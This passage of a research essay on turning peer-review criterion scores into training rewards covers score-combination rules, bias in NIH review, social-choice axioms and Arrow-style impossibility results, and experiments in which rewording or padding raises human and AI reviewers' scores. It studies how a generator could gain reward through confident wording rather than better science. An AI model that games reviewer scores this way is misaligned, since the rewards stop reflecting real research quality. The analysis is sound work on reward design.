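To see how much the gaps matter, Kitch and Shah simulate a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average rating. They then replace each rating with the one implied by the reviewer's own criterion scores. This changes the decision for about 16% of papers, or roughly 3,000 of 18,789. If both versions accept the same number of papers, more than a quarter of the accepted papers are replaced by others. For comparison, two random selections of 29% would disagree on 41% of papers.

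The figure is large partly because many papers score near the threshold. In the same simulation, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one level. Area chairs make the real decisions, and they don't just average the ratings.

Kitch and Shah add that a reviewer can have a good reason to depart from the shared rule, such as a consideration that the criteria don't cover. For example, a reviewer who discovers that authors collected data without consent might give an overall score far below the one the rule predicts. Correcting that score to fit the rule would ignore the most important fact in the review. The 16% therefore includes decisions that depend on justified departures as well as unjustified ones.

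The NIH data suggest that most departures are noise or personal taste. If departures mostly reflected something about an application that the criteria miss, different reviewers of the same applicant should depart in the same direction. But in Erosheva and colleagues' model, differences between applicants account for less than 2% of the variance that remains after the criterion scores. About 20% comes from some reviewers being generally harsher than others, and nearly all of the rest is specific to the individual review. These results don't rule out one alert reviewer noticing what the others missed, and NIH's five criteria leave less uncovered than ICLR's three.

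A developer could use the gaps to decide which reviews to check before training on them. Conference organisers have used them similarly, asking area chairs to look more closely at reviews with large gaps. Deleting those reviews automatically would be riskier, because it would remove the reasons a developer might want an overall recommendation.

#### AI reviewers have their own rules

If an AI reviewer supplies the reward, the generator learns from how that model combines the criteria. Kitch and Shah estimated separate functions from criterion scores to overall scores for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and human reviewers on the same ICLR 2024 papers. GPT-4o was much more consistent than the thousands of human reviewers, with a mean squared error of 0.32 around its own best-fitting function, compared with 1.25 for the humans. Llama was barely more consistent than the humans, at 1.14.

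A model can combine criterion scores consistently but still differently from human reviewers. For the criterion scores that human reviewers typically gave, the root mean squared difference from the human function was about one rating point for GPT-4o and about 2.3 for Llama. Some of this difference may come from rating uniformly higher or lower, which does no harm in group-relative training. But the functions also differed in shape. Each further point of presentation added less and less to GPT-4o's rating when the other two scores were 2, but more and more when they were 3. The human function was close to a straight line in both cases.

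Both models are old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current AI reviewers. The test takes few resources, though, and a developer could run it on any reviewer model that produces both kinds of score.

### Bias that the criterion scores already contain

If reviewers introduced unfairness mainly when they combined the criteria, a developer could avoid it by applying fixed weights to the criterion scores. Erosheva and colleagues tested a version of this idea. NIH introduced separate criterion scores in 2009, and psychological research suggested that stating the criteria in advance might reduce social bias. Yet in 2014–2016, NIH funded 10.2% of Black investigators' applications for R01 grants, a standard type of NIH research grant, compared with 18.5% of white investigators' applications.

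Erosheva and colleagues tested whether reviewers combined the criterion scores in ways that disadvantaged Black applicants, for example by counting the same weakness more heavily. They matched 890 applications from Black investigators with 1,676 from white investigators on career stage, gender, type of degree, area of science and other characteristics. They used the scores that reviewers gave before meeting to discuss the applications. On NIH's scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst.

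| What the model accounts for | Gap in overall score |
|---|---|
| Structure of the review process, including area of science | 0.466 |
| The same, plus details of the applicant and application | 0.350 |
| The same, plus the five criterion scores | 0.014 |

A gap of 0.35 is big enough to matter, because near the funding line a change of 0.3 points moves an application from about the 15th percentile to the 20th. But the gap nearly disappears once the model includes the criterion scores.

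Reviewers combined the scores slightly differently for Black applicants. A point on approach counted for 0.041 more, so weak methods were penalised slightly more, but most of the other criteria counted for less. For an application with a 4 on every criterion, the estimates imply a negligible net difference of about 0.04 points in the Black applicant's favour.

The disparity was in the criterion scores themselves, and Black applicants received worse average scores on all five. The gap was widest on approach, the criterion with the most weight, where they averaged 4.75 compared with 4.12 for a random sample of white applicants. Erosheva and colleagues conclude that the criterion scores "absorb rather than mitigate" the disparity.

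This doesn't prove that the criterion scores were biased. The possible explanations Erosheva and colleagues mention include reviewers' implicit racial preferences, differences in research topics and publication records, and disadvantages that build up over a career. It also doesn't prove that the disparity arose before reviewers settled on an overall score, because the data would look the same if reviewers started from an overall impression and chose criterion scores to match. Either way, recombining the scores with fixed weights would have left most of the gap in place.

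The same reasoning applies to irrelevant features of a text, such as polish. If polish raises every criterion score by 0.3, it also raises any weighted average of those scores by 0.3. If it raises some scores more than others, the choice of weights can reduce the effect on the average but can't eliminate it unless some criterion is unaffected.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* found this uneven pattern in a randomised trial where participants judged reviews instead of papers. The experimenters padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising their average length from 268 words to 755 without adding information. They then asked 458 reviewers and area chairs to each assess either the original or the padded version of one review. Padding raised the average overall score by 0.56 on a seven-point scale and raised all four criterion scores, which used five-point scales.

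| Criterion | Increase from padding |
|---|---|
| Covers everything it should | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its judgments | 0.31 |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

A developer who rewarded these criteria separately could shift weight from coverage to understanding and cut the extra reward for padding by more than two-thirds. But padded reviews would still get higher rewards if only understanding counted.

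## Whether criterion scores can be combined without arbitrariness

Applying one rule to every review would stop a paper's rating from depending on how its particular reviewers weigh the criteria, though it can't remove bias that the criterion scores already contain. But the rule is hard to choose. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2021) describes one that the organisers of AAAI 2013, an artificial intelligence conference, wrote by hand. They wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe ones, so they told reviewers how to turn eight criterion scores, each from 1 to 6, into a recommendation. A "strong accept" required at least one 5 or 6 and no 1. Under that rule, a paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else deserved a strong accept, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

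Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. Like Kitch and Shah after them, they look for a single map $f$ from criterion scores to overall ratings that fits all the reviewers as well as possible. The map must never give a lower rating when a criterion score rises. They then apply $f$ to the criterion scores in each review to get a new overall rating, which organisers can use to replace or check the reviewer's own.

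### The loss and the three axioms

"As well as possible" needs a definition. Let $y_{ia}$ be reviewer $i$'s overall rating of paper $a$, $x_{ia}$ the criterion scores in the same review, and $P(i)$ the papers that reviewer $i$ reviewed. Noothigattu and colleagues choose the $f$ that minimises the $L(p,q)$ loss,

$$\left[\sum_i \left(\sum_{a \in P(i)} |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|^p\right)^{q/p}\right]^{1/q}.$$

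The inner sum combines the gaps between one reviewer's ratings and the map into a single number, and the outer sum combines those numbers across reviewers. A larger $p$ puts more weight on each reviewer's biggest gaps, and a larger $q$ puts more on the reviewers whom the map fits worst. Suppose the map misses one reviewer's two ratings by 3 and 4, and another's by 0 and 5. With $p = q = 1$, the loss is 7 + 5 = 12. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, each reviewer contributes 5 and the loss is 10. Setting $p = q = 2$ gives ordinary least squares.

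Nobody knows the correct rating of a paper, so we can't test which $p$ and $q$ give the most accurate map. Noothigattu and colleagues instead use social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They list axioms, or properties that a reasonable method should have, and check which values of $p$ and $q$ satisfy them. For this step they assume that every reviewer reviews every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, so they can disagree only about the overall rating.

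| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Consensus | If all reviewers give a paper the same rating, the map gives it that rating too |
| Efficiency | If one paper's ratings, sorted by size, are each at least as high as another's, its mapped rating is at least as high |
| Strategyproofness | No reviewer can bring the mapped ratings closer to their own true ratings by misreporting |

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that $p = q = 1$ is the only choice that satisfies all three.

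### Why only the median qualifies

With $p = q = 1$, the loss is the sum of the absolute gaps. In the simplified setting, the map that minimises it gives each paper the median of its ratings, or the lower of the two middle ratings if the number of reviewers is even.

Suppose three reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores but overall ratings of 4, 6 and 8. The ratings' distances from the median, 6, add up to 4, while their distances from 5 or from 7 add up to 5. If the third reviewer reports 10 instead of 8 to pull the result up, the median stays at 6. Least squares maps the criterion scores to the mean rating, which rises from 6 to 6.67, closer to the reviewer's true rating of 8. The reviewer can move the median only by reporting less than 6, which would lower it.

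The median also satisfies the other two axioms. If all of a paper's ratings are the same, the median equals that rating, and raising some of the ratings can't lower the median.

Every other choice of $p$ and $q$ breaks at least one axiom. If $q$ is greater than 1, a reviewer can move the mapped rating closer to their own opinion by exaggerating. For example, two reviewers who rate a paper 4 and 6 produce a mapped rating of 5, but the more generous one can raise it to 6 by reporting 8.

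More surprisingly, efficiency fails if $q$ is 1 and $p$ is greater than 1 but finite. Suppose $p = 2$ and there are two papers, neither of which scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. Three reviewers give the first paper 0, 1 and 0, and the second paper 0, 0 and 1. Each reviewer's pair of ratings is a point on a plane, and the method picks the point with the smallest total distance to all three. By symmetry, both papers get the same mapped rating, 0.21. If the third reviewer lowers the second paper's 1 to 0.5, the mapped ratings fall to 0.12 for the first paper and 0.15 for the second, so lowering the second paper's rating moves it ahead of the first.

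With $q = 1$ and an infinite $p$, only each reviewer's largest gap counts. The map can then break consensus by differing from a rating on which everyone agrees, as long as each reviewer has a gap at least as large on another paper.

### The IJCAI 2017 analysis

Noothigattu and colleagues applied their method to IJCAI 2017, another artificial intelligence conference. In their data, 1,725 reviewers wrote 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers, giving scores from 1 to 10 for originality, relevance, significance, writing, technical quality and the paper overall. They ranked the papers by the median of each paper's mapped ratings and took the top 649, the number the conference had accepted. This set included 79.2% of the accepted papers and left out about 135.

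They believe their selection is better because it represents the whole community's opinion, but the overlap isn't evidence for that. The overlap also doesn't isolate the effect of uniform weighting, since the conference didn't have to accept the papers with the highest median ratings.

The choice of loss also matters a good deal. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the papers selected with $p = q = 1$ and with $p = q = 2$ overlapped by 88%. Switching from absolute to squared gaps therefore replaced 12% of the selected papers, more than half as many as switching from the conference's decisions to the learned map.

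On average, the map differed from a reviewer's ratings by only 0.47 points per paper, which Noothigattu and colleagues take as a sign that it represents the community reasonably well. Some of this close fit comes from the map's flexibility, which Kitch and Shah limit with their penalty. Five criteria with ten possible scores each allow 100,000 combinations, far more than the number of reviews. If a combination appears only once, the map can match that reviewer's rating exactly unless the review conflicts with another, such as one with higher criterion scores and a lower rating. Noothigattu and colleagues respond to the concern about overfitting by saying that they are aggregating opinions about reviews they already have, not predicting new ones. That is a fair answer for a conference, but a reward has to score papers that nobody has reviewed.

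ICLR's form suits the method better, because its 64 combinations have nearly 1,200 reviews each on average in the 2026 data.

A uniform rule also does not settle disagreements about the criterion scores themselves. Noothigattu and colleagues kept one random review of each IJCAI paper, learned a new map and selected the top papers again. The new selection overlapped with their selection from all the reviews by only about 60%.

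AAAI 2022 later applied a learned map to reviews with eight criteria, as Gouk and Shah report in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*. In 177 reviews, the reviewer's overall rating differed from the mapped one by at least 2 points on a ten-point scale, and the largest difference was 7. The conference alerted the people overseeing those papers and left the decisions to them. With eight criteria, even more combinations of scores are likely to be rare, so 177 may understate how many reviewers used unusual weights.

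### What the median ignores

In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) object that the median is too crude. Suppose three reviewers rate one paper 3, 1 and 4, and another paper 2, 3 and 9, in the same order. Both papers have a median of 3, even though two of the three reviewers prefer the second paper, one of them by five points. The means do differ, at 2.67 for the first paper and 4.67 for the second.

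Barceló and colleagues propose a stronger axiom called consistency. One paper's result must be strictly higher than another's if, after each paper's ratings are sorted by size, each of its ratings is at least as high as the other's in the same position and at least one is higher. The second paper meets that condition, since its ratings of 2, 3 and 9 are at least as high as the first paper's 1, 3 and 4, and two of them are higher. Least squares satisfies consistency, as does any other loss with $p = q > 1$.

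Barceló and colleagues prove, however, that no method can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together if its results change smoothly with the ratings. Their proof uses two reviewers and two papers. Suppose the first reviewer thinks both papers deserve a 5, while the second would give one a 6 and the other a 5. Consensus requires that the paper with two 5s get a 5. Consistency requires that the other paper score higher, and the mean gives it 5.5. The first reviewer can lower its score to exactly 5 by reporting a 4 for it. Smoothness guarantees a similar opportunity under any method that satisfies consensus and consistency.

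Barceló and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between satisfying the axioms and capturing what a majority of reviewers agree on. That fits their example, but consistency is not the same as majority rule. Suppose three reviewers rate one paper 5, 5 and 1 and another 4, 4 and 9. Two of the three prefer the first paper, which also has the higher median, but the second has the higher mean, 5.67 to 3.67. Because the mean reflects how strongly reviewers disagree, it can support the majority's preference or go against it.

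#### When reviewers disagree about the criteria

Their more damaging results concern the assumption that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores. Real reviewers score the same paper differently, and without that assumption the original axioms fail for every finite $p$ and $q$.

The failure of consensus is the least worrying. Suppose soundness is the only criterion. One reviewer gives two papers 1 and 2 for soundness, another gives them 3 and 4, and both rate the papers 4 and 6 overall. The map has to give a soundness score of 3 at least as high a rating as a score of 2, but in the data the 3 came with a 4 and the 2 came with a 6. Under $p = q = 1$ the map assigns 4 to both scores, so the second paper ends up with less than the 6 that both reviewers gave it. A defender can reply that the method's purpose is to override ratings that don't fit the criterion scores. Barceló and colleagues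 also show that a weaker form of consensus holds, where reviewers agree on the criterion scores as well as the rating.

The lack of continuity is harder to excuse. In the next example soundness is again the only criterion, but reviewers can give fractional scores.

| Reviewer | Soundness of paper 1 | Rating of paper 1 | Soundness of paper 2 | Rating of paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 2.99 | 8 |
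| Second | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Two reviewers paired a soundness score of 3 with a rating of 4, which conflicts with the first reviewer's rating of 8 for a soundness score of 2.99. With $p = q = 1$, the map resolves the conflict by lowering the 8 to 4, so Paper 2's mapped ratings are 4, 4 and 8, with a median of 4. If the first reviewer had scored soundness 0.02 higher, at 3.01, there would be no conflict, the 8 would stand, and the paper's median rating would double to 8.

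ICLR's form allows only whole-number scores, but a reward model can predict fractional ones. A developer can avoid most of the sudden jumps in reward between nearby scores by estimating the map from criterion scores to reward once, from many human reviews, and interpolating between whole-number scores. A draft with a predicted soundness of 3.01 would then receive only a slightly higher reward than one with 2.99.

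Barceló and colleagues also suggest, only as a proof of concept, fitting a weighted sum to each reviewer's scores and then combining the weights. This restores continuity and, as long as every criterion matters to at least one reviewer, consistency. It loses even the weaker form of consensus, because a weighted sum can't match every reviewer exactly. It also needs more data than conferences have. With ICLR's three criteria, three weights and a constant must be estimated for each reviewer, and the average reviewer in 2026 wrote only about four reviews.

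They also point out that the axioms fail even with a single criterion, when there is nothing to combine. Their results therefore count against this family of methods but not against combining criteria in general.

### Heesen's impossibility argument

Heesen (2021) argues more generally in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* that even a single reviewer who scores grant proposals on several criteria will in many cases be unable to avoid commensuration bias.

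Heesen counts it as bias to let a single criterion overrule all the others regardless of the proposals, or to give different overall scores to proposals with identical criterion scores. The first is much narrower than Lee's idea of a skewed priority, and Heesen chose it because it doesn't require a view about the right weights. A rule that avoids both biases and can handle any set of proposals has to meet four conditions.

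| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives an overall score for every possible combination of criterion scores |
| Weak Pareto | A proposal that scores higher than another on every criterion gets a higher overall score |
| Non-dominance | No criterion always decides the order of two proposals regardless of the rest |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two proposals depends only on their own criterion scores |

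With three or more proposals, no rule meets all four if scores on different criteria aren't comparable. This is a version of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 about voters ranking candidates, and that Amartya Sen later generalised. Heesen replaces the voters with criteria.

Suppose three papers have scores for soundness, contribution and presentation of (4, 2, 3), (3, 4, 2) and (2, 3, 4), and we prefer whichever paper wins on more criteria. The first beats the second on soundness and presentation, the second beats the third on soundness and contribution, and the third beats the first on contribution and presentation, so the preferences form a cycle. Other rules avoid the cycle, but by Arrow's theorem they break one of the theorem's conditions.

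#### What the argument assumes about scores

A weighted average meets all four conditions without contradicting the theorem because it treats points on different criteria as comparable. Heesen assumes that a criterion score shows at most how large the differences are on its own criterion, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Under this assumption, statements such as "the difference in innovation is larger than the difference in methods" have no meaning, and renumbering one criterion's scale shouldn't affect the ranking.

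Renumbering the levels of one criterion can change which paper has the higher weighted average. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, paper A with scores of 4, 2 and 3 averages 3.2, and paper B with scores of 2, 4 and 3 averages 2.8. If the form numbered the four levels of contribution, the second criterion, as 1, 3, 5 and 7 instead of 1 to 4, the same reviews and weights would give A 3.5 and B 3.7.

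Multiplying the scores has a related weakness, because it needs a meaningful zero. A paper with scores of 4, 4 and 1 beats a paper with three 2s, by 16 to 8. If the scale started at 0 instead of 1, each score would drop by one, the products would be 0 and 1, and the order would flip. Taking the lowest score makes sense only if a 2 for soundness is as bad as a 2 for contribution.

Heesen thinks that peer reviewers wouldn't usually find comparisons across criteria informative. ICLR's form offers some basis for them, since a 3 means "good" on every criterion. But the shared label doesn't show that going from fair to good is worth as much for presentation as for soundness. Reviewers do trade the criteria off whenever they write an overall recommendation, and Heesen's argument depends on whether those trade-offs reflect real comparisons or just habit.

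Adding reviewers doesn't help unless the criteria are comparable. Heesen draws on results by the economist Kevin Roberts and the philosopher Christian List for panels of reviewers who each score several criteria. The table assumes at least three proposals and the panel versions of universal domain, weak Pareto and independence.

| Scores comparable across reviewers? | Scores comparable across criteria? | Consequence |
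|---|---|---|
| No | No | One reviewer's score on one criterion decides |
| Yes | No | One criterion decides |
| No | Yes | One reviewer decides |
| Yes | Yes | A rule can avoid all of these |

A reward model trained on thousands of reviews is usually in the second row at best. Averaging over reviewers already treats their scores as comparable, but it does not determine how many points of soundness equal one point of contribution.

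### Which conditions a reward designer can drop

Heesen suggests treating the theorem as a list of options, since some ways of violating its conditions may be less bad than others. The argument is about grant agencies, which rank a batch of proposals to decide which to fund. Training that compares several drafts at a time is similar enough that the same options apply.

A designer can hardly drop universal domain or weak Pareto. Universal domain is needed because a generator can produce any mix of strengths and weaknesses, and training needs a reward for each draft. Without weak Pareto, a draft could improve on every criterion and get the same reward or even a lower one.

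A developer can openly drop non-dominance by giving soundness strict priority, so that contribution and presentation only break ties. Heesen would call this bias because people who ask for several criteria usually want each to carry some weight, though a developer might reasonably call it a policy.

Independence is easy to drop by accident. Liu, Dong and colleagues' GDPO method puts each criterion on a common scale within a group of drafts before adding the scores, so the order of two drafts can depend on a third. This happens with A and B when soundness and contribution each have a weight of 0.4. If the third draft scores (1, 3, 3), soundness varies more than contribution across the group, so each point of soundness counts for less and B scores 0.34 higher than A. If the third draft scores (3, 1, 3) instead, A leads by the same amount, even though neither A nor B has changed. Normalising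 only the final sum would avoid this.

Sometimes a designer has a good reason to consider the other drafts. A grant reviewer might favour a genetics proposal because the competition already has many strong proposals on antibiotics, and a developer who selects ten papers might want them to cover different topics. Heesen sympathises with such reasons but would add a separate criterion for them, such as uniqueness, so that the scores reflect them.

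The simplest option is to treat the criteria as comparable. A developer who sets weights of 0.5 for soundness and 0.3 for contribution declares that three points of soundness are worth five of contribution. The impossibility then disappears, leaving only the question of whether that exchange rate is a good one.

A gate requires no exchange rate between soundness and contribution. Suppose the minimum soundness score is 3 ("good"), drafts that pass are ranked by contribution, and drafts that fail are ranked below them by soundness. This ranking meets all four of Heesen's conditions, although it treats 3 as a fixed standard, which Heesen's assumption about scales excludes. A developer has to defend only the choice of "good" soundness as the minimum.

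### Using a learned map as a reward

A learned map takes the relative weights of the criteria from reviewers. In the ICLR 2026 coefficients, for example, one point of contribution counts about as much as one and a half points of soundness. Applying the same map to every draft gives drafts with the same criterion scores the same reward. The map has only 64 entries, so a developer can read all of it.

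Developers probably don't need strategyproofness, the axiom that rules out least squares. It protects against reviewers who exaggerate because they know how the method works, but most reviewers in an archive wrote before anyone used their ratings for training. When over a thousand reviews share the same combination of criterion scores, a single review could also hardly move the mean. The axiom doesn't protect against a generator that learns how to raise its criterion scores.

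The mean gives a minority of reviewers more influence than the median does. In the earlier case, 60% of reviewers stress contribution and prefer B, while 40% stress soundness and prefer A. The median map gives A 2.8 and B 3.2, the same scores it would give without the minority. The mean map gives A 2.96 and B 3.04. B scores higher under both maps, but under the mean a small improvement in A would be enough to put it ahead.

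The minority may be a whole field. Noothigattu and colleagues note that theoretical and applied researchers may weigh the criteria differently and that a conference might want a separate map for each group. They leave open how to find such groups efficiently in the data.

A learned map also leaves out any reason the criteria don't cover, as in the earlier example of data collected without consent. Heesen answers that if there is a valid reason to rate two equally scored proposals differently, that reason should have its own criterion. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly suggest that organisers ask reviewers what the form is missing. A developer who trains on old reviews can't add a question to them, but can add a separate check to the reward.

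None of the axioms concerns whether the community's priorities are good. If reviewers undervalue replications, as Lee argues that journals do, the map will undervalue them in every case. The consensus axiom even requires this, because if every reviewer gives a careful replication a 4, the map must also give it a 4. The organisers of AAAI 2013 wanted to change what reviewers rewarded, but a map learned from the reviewers' usual ratings would have preserved their existing priorities.

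In the map learned from IJCAI 2017, technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear influence on the rating, while writing mattered mainly when it was very bad or excellent. A developer might want to keep this feature, since better prose in an averagely written paper would raise the rating little through the writing score. The developer can change other features by hand. For example, a developer who thinks reviewers are too generous to bold claims with thin evidence can lower every entry with a soundness score of 1 or 2 until B falls behind A. Anyone who disagrees can see which entries changed and by how much.

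## Whether the criterion scores measure different things

Lowering a map's entries for weak soundness, weighting soundness heavily, or using a gate penalises weak research only if reviewers' soundness scores depend on the research. If confident wording raises those scores, all three methods reward confident wording.

### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of something influences the ratings of its separate qualities. For example, a reviewer may rate a paper's experiments too high because they enjoyed reading it, or too low because they found it tedious. If the effect were strong enough, ICLR's three criterion scores would all measure the reviewer's overall opinion of the paper.

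The criterion scores move together. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) groups conference papers by one human reviewer's overall rating and plots the scores that the other reviewers gave. Soundness, contribution and presentation scores all follow the same trend as the overall rating. But this could also happen without a halo effect, because careful researchers may both run better experiments and write more clearly.

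A simple model shows how far archived reviews can separate the two explanations. Write reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$ on criterion $k$ as

$$x_{ijk} = q_{ik} + t_i + u_{ij} + e_{ijk},$$

where $q_{ik}$ is the paper's real quality on that criterion, $t_i$ is a general impression that all its reviewers share, $u_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s personal impression and $e_{ijk}$ is random error. If these parts are independent of each other, the covariance between one reviewer's soundness and contribution scores is

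$$\text{Cov}(q_s, q_c) + \text{Var}(t) + \text{Var}(u).$$

Comparing one reviewer's soundness score with a different reviewer's contribution score removes $\text{Var}(u)$, the part of the covariance due to personal impressions. If the covariance were 0.5 within reviewers and 0.2 between them, personal impressions would account for 0.3. The other 0.2 could come from papers that are good in several ways or from a reaction to fluent prose that all the reviewers share, and no number of extra reviews can separate the two. The trend in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* is ambiguous in the same way. It comes from comparing different reviewers, so personal impressions can't explain it, but a shared reaction could.

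Only an experiment can settle whether the criterion scores measure different things. The experimenters have to change one quality of a paper, hold the others fixed, and assign the versions to reviewers who don't know what changed. To test whether wording affects the soundness score, they have to reword the paper without changing its methods, data, results or claims. To test whether the score responds to soundness, they have to add flaws to the research and leave the writing alone. Reviewers also need to score each criterion separately. Some papers should get harmless edits as a control, because any change to a text may move its scores a little.

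Spillover occurs when a quality that one criterion should measure changes the score on another, as when better wording raises the soundness score. A halo effect is one possible cause. Reviewers may also infer careful experiments from careful prose, which is unreliable when a generator writes fluently regardless of what it did. Or clearer writing may help reviewers see evidence they had missed, in which case the higher score is more accurate.

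Human reviewers can distinguish between criteria when a difference is obvious, and they mostly did so in the simulated NIH review. In the padding trial, however, adding filler raised the scores on every criterion.

### Language editing and economists' ratings

The experiment that Bichler and Gopal cite on language editing comes close to the wording test. For *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors together spent about six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. One improved the structure and the other polished the sentences. The editors were told not to change the content, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed.

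Thirty economists then each judged five original and five edited papers, never both versions of the same paper. They were not told about the editing, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. Eighteen writing experts, who judged the papers separately, rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better written.

| Economists' judgment | Originals | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
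| Overall quality | – | +0.20 standard deviations |
| Chance of accepting the paper for a conference | 58.8% | +8.4 points |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | 33.1% | +4.1 points |
| Chance of rejecting it without review | 47.7% | −5.1 points (not significant) |
| Quality of the writing | – | +0.20 standard deviations (borderline) |

Editing seemed to help badly written papers more. It raised their probability of conference acceptance by 11 points, compared with 6 for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

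The economists rated the papers higher overall, but Feld and colleagues did not ask them to rate soundness or contribution. An overall rating may legitimately reflect the writing, so its rise is weaker evidence of spillover than a rise in a soundness score would be.

Ratings of overall quality and of writing both rose by about 0.4 points on the same eleven-point scale. If writing made up a fifth of the overall judgment, roughly presentation's share in the ICLR regressions, a 0.4-point gain in writing would raise the overall rating by only 0.08 points. The economists therefore probably thought that something besides the writing had improved, though both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors about half their size.

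The economists may have thought that editing improved the contribution, and they may have been right to think so. The editors' guidelines listed the key information that an abstract should contain, and the writing experts found the main message much easier to locate in the edited versions. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, so they could easily have missed a contribution that was hard to find in the original. Giving every economist a plain list of the paper's claims and results would help test this. If editing still raised the ratings, better information would be a less likely explanation.

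Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment on how scientists respond to the writing in academic papers, and it had the opposite result. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong varied the readability of the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the more readable versions. Four papers are too few to outweigh the newer study, but the effect of clear writing on human reviewers may depend on the field and the decade.

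### AI reviewers and reworded papers

Li and colleagues ran the wording test on AI reviewers and recorded every criterion score. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six levels of human rating, and told two AI models to reword them without changing the science. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the wording in one direction. For example, one version stated a paper's novelty confidently and another cautiously. Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) then scored the originals and the rewrites. Each used both standard review instructions and strict ones, which required concrete evidence for high ratings and ruled out rewarding presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

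Three aspects of wording mattered most. The table shows how much higher the assertive version scored than the cautious one on the 1-to-4 scale, averaged over reviewers and rewriting models.

| Aspect of wording | Instructions | Soundness | Contribution | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | Standard | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| | Strict | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Confidence about novelty | Standard | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
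| | Strict | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Breadth of the claims | Standard | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| | Strict | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The presentation score ought to respond to wording, but it changed least, while soundness and contribution rose. A developer watching the presentation score for signs of polish would have seen almost none.

Some of the drop in contribution scores may be fair, since a paper that claims less offers less. But soundness should not fall when a paper makes weaker claims on the same evidence, because the evidence supports those claims at least as well as before. Cautious wording about novelty nevertheless lowered soundness by about 0.1, while narrower claims left it unchanged and lowered contribution by about 0.15. These reviewers therefore did not reward authors for matching their claims to their evidence, which TMLR asks authors to do.

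The rewrites may have changed the content, because the automatic checks covered citations, equations, code and similar structures but not meaning. Some assertive versions may therefore have claimed more than the originals. But overclaiming should lower a soundness score, so it would make the assertive versions' higher soundness scores harder to justify.

#### Small averages and falling scores

The rewrites had small effects on average. No type of rewrite changed an average criterion score by more than about 0.16 points. For comparison, in human reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025, papers chosen for talks scored 0.70 points higher on soundness than rejected papers. The assertive rewrites raised the overall rating, which runs to 10, by an average of 0.16 points, and the cautious ones lowered it by 0.14.

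Many scores also fell. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewrites about 0.2 points below the originals on average, and most of the assertive rewrites scored lower too. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, foregrounding a paper's contributions raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's overall rating by 0.33 points and lowered Sonnet 5's by 0.38. Low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. Emphasizing the evidence more raised ratings that started between 1 and 3 by 1.05 points, but lowered those that started at 8 or above by 0.19. Some of this is regression to the mean, because an unusually low score is partly due to chance and a second score will usually be higher.

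The direction of the effect was much more consistent than its size. Averaged over reviewers, rewriting models and instructions, the version that stressed its evidence scored higher than the version that played it down for 116 of the 120 papers. A small advantage can matter a lot near a cut-off. When Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote papers to stress their evidence, GPT-5.5's average rating under standard instructions rose by only 0.22 points, but the share of papers it rated 6 or higher rose from 50% to 70%. Requiring a minimum soundness score could have the same problem.

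#### What strict instructions changed

Strict instructions lowered the average overall rating of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but left the papers in much the same order (rank correlation 0.86). The harshness itself would therefore make little difference in group-relative training.

Stricter instructions also did not make the scores steadier. The gaps in soundness scores between assertive and cautious versions grew slightly, as the table shows. How much a paper gained from rewriting under one set of instructions barely predicted how much it gained under the other, with a correlation of 0.08. The models still rewarded presentation when told not to, perhaps because the wording made the science seem stronger.

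The reviewers also differed in which criterion scores moved with the overall rating. When a rewrite raised the overall rating from Qwen 3.5 Flash under standard instructions, the contribution score usually rose too, with a correlation of about 0.74. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same correlation was close to zero. A developer who used criterion scores to explain why an overall rating rose could get a different explanation from each model.

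### Papers with faults added

A soundness score that responded slightly to wording would still be useful if it responded strongly to real faults. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested the response to faults by damaging the reasoning in accepted papers. They treat a paper as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main findings. They used a language model to break one link at a time.

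| Link changed | What the edit did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claimed more than the conclusions support | A method that beat certain earlier methods now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Added a result that the experiments never produced | A 5% gain in accuracy comes with an "even greater improvement of 7%" |
| Result | Weakened a result on which a conclusion depends | A consistency score of 0.907 in a table becomes 0.807 |

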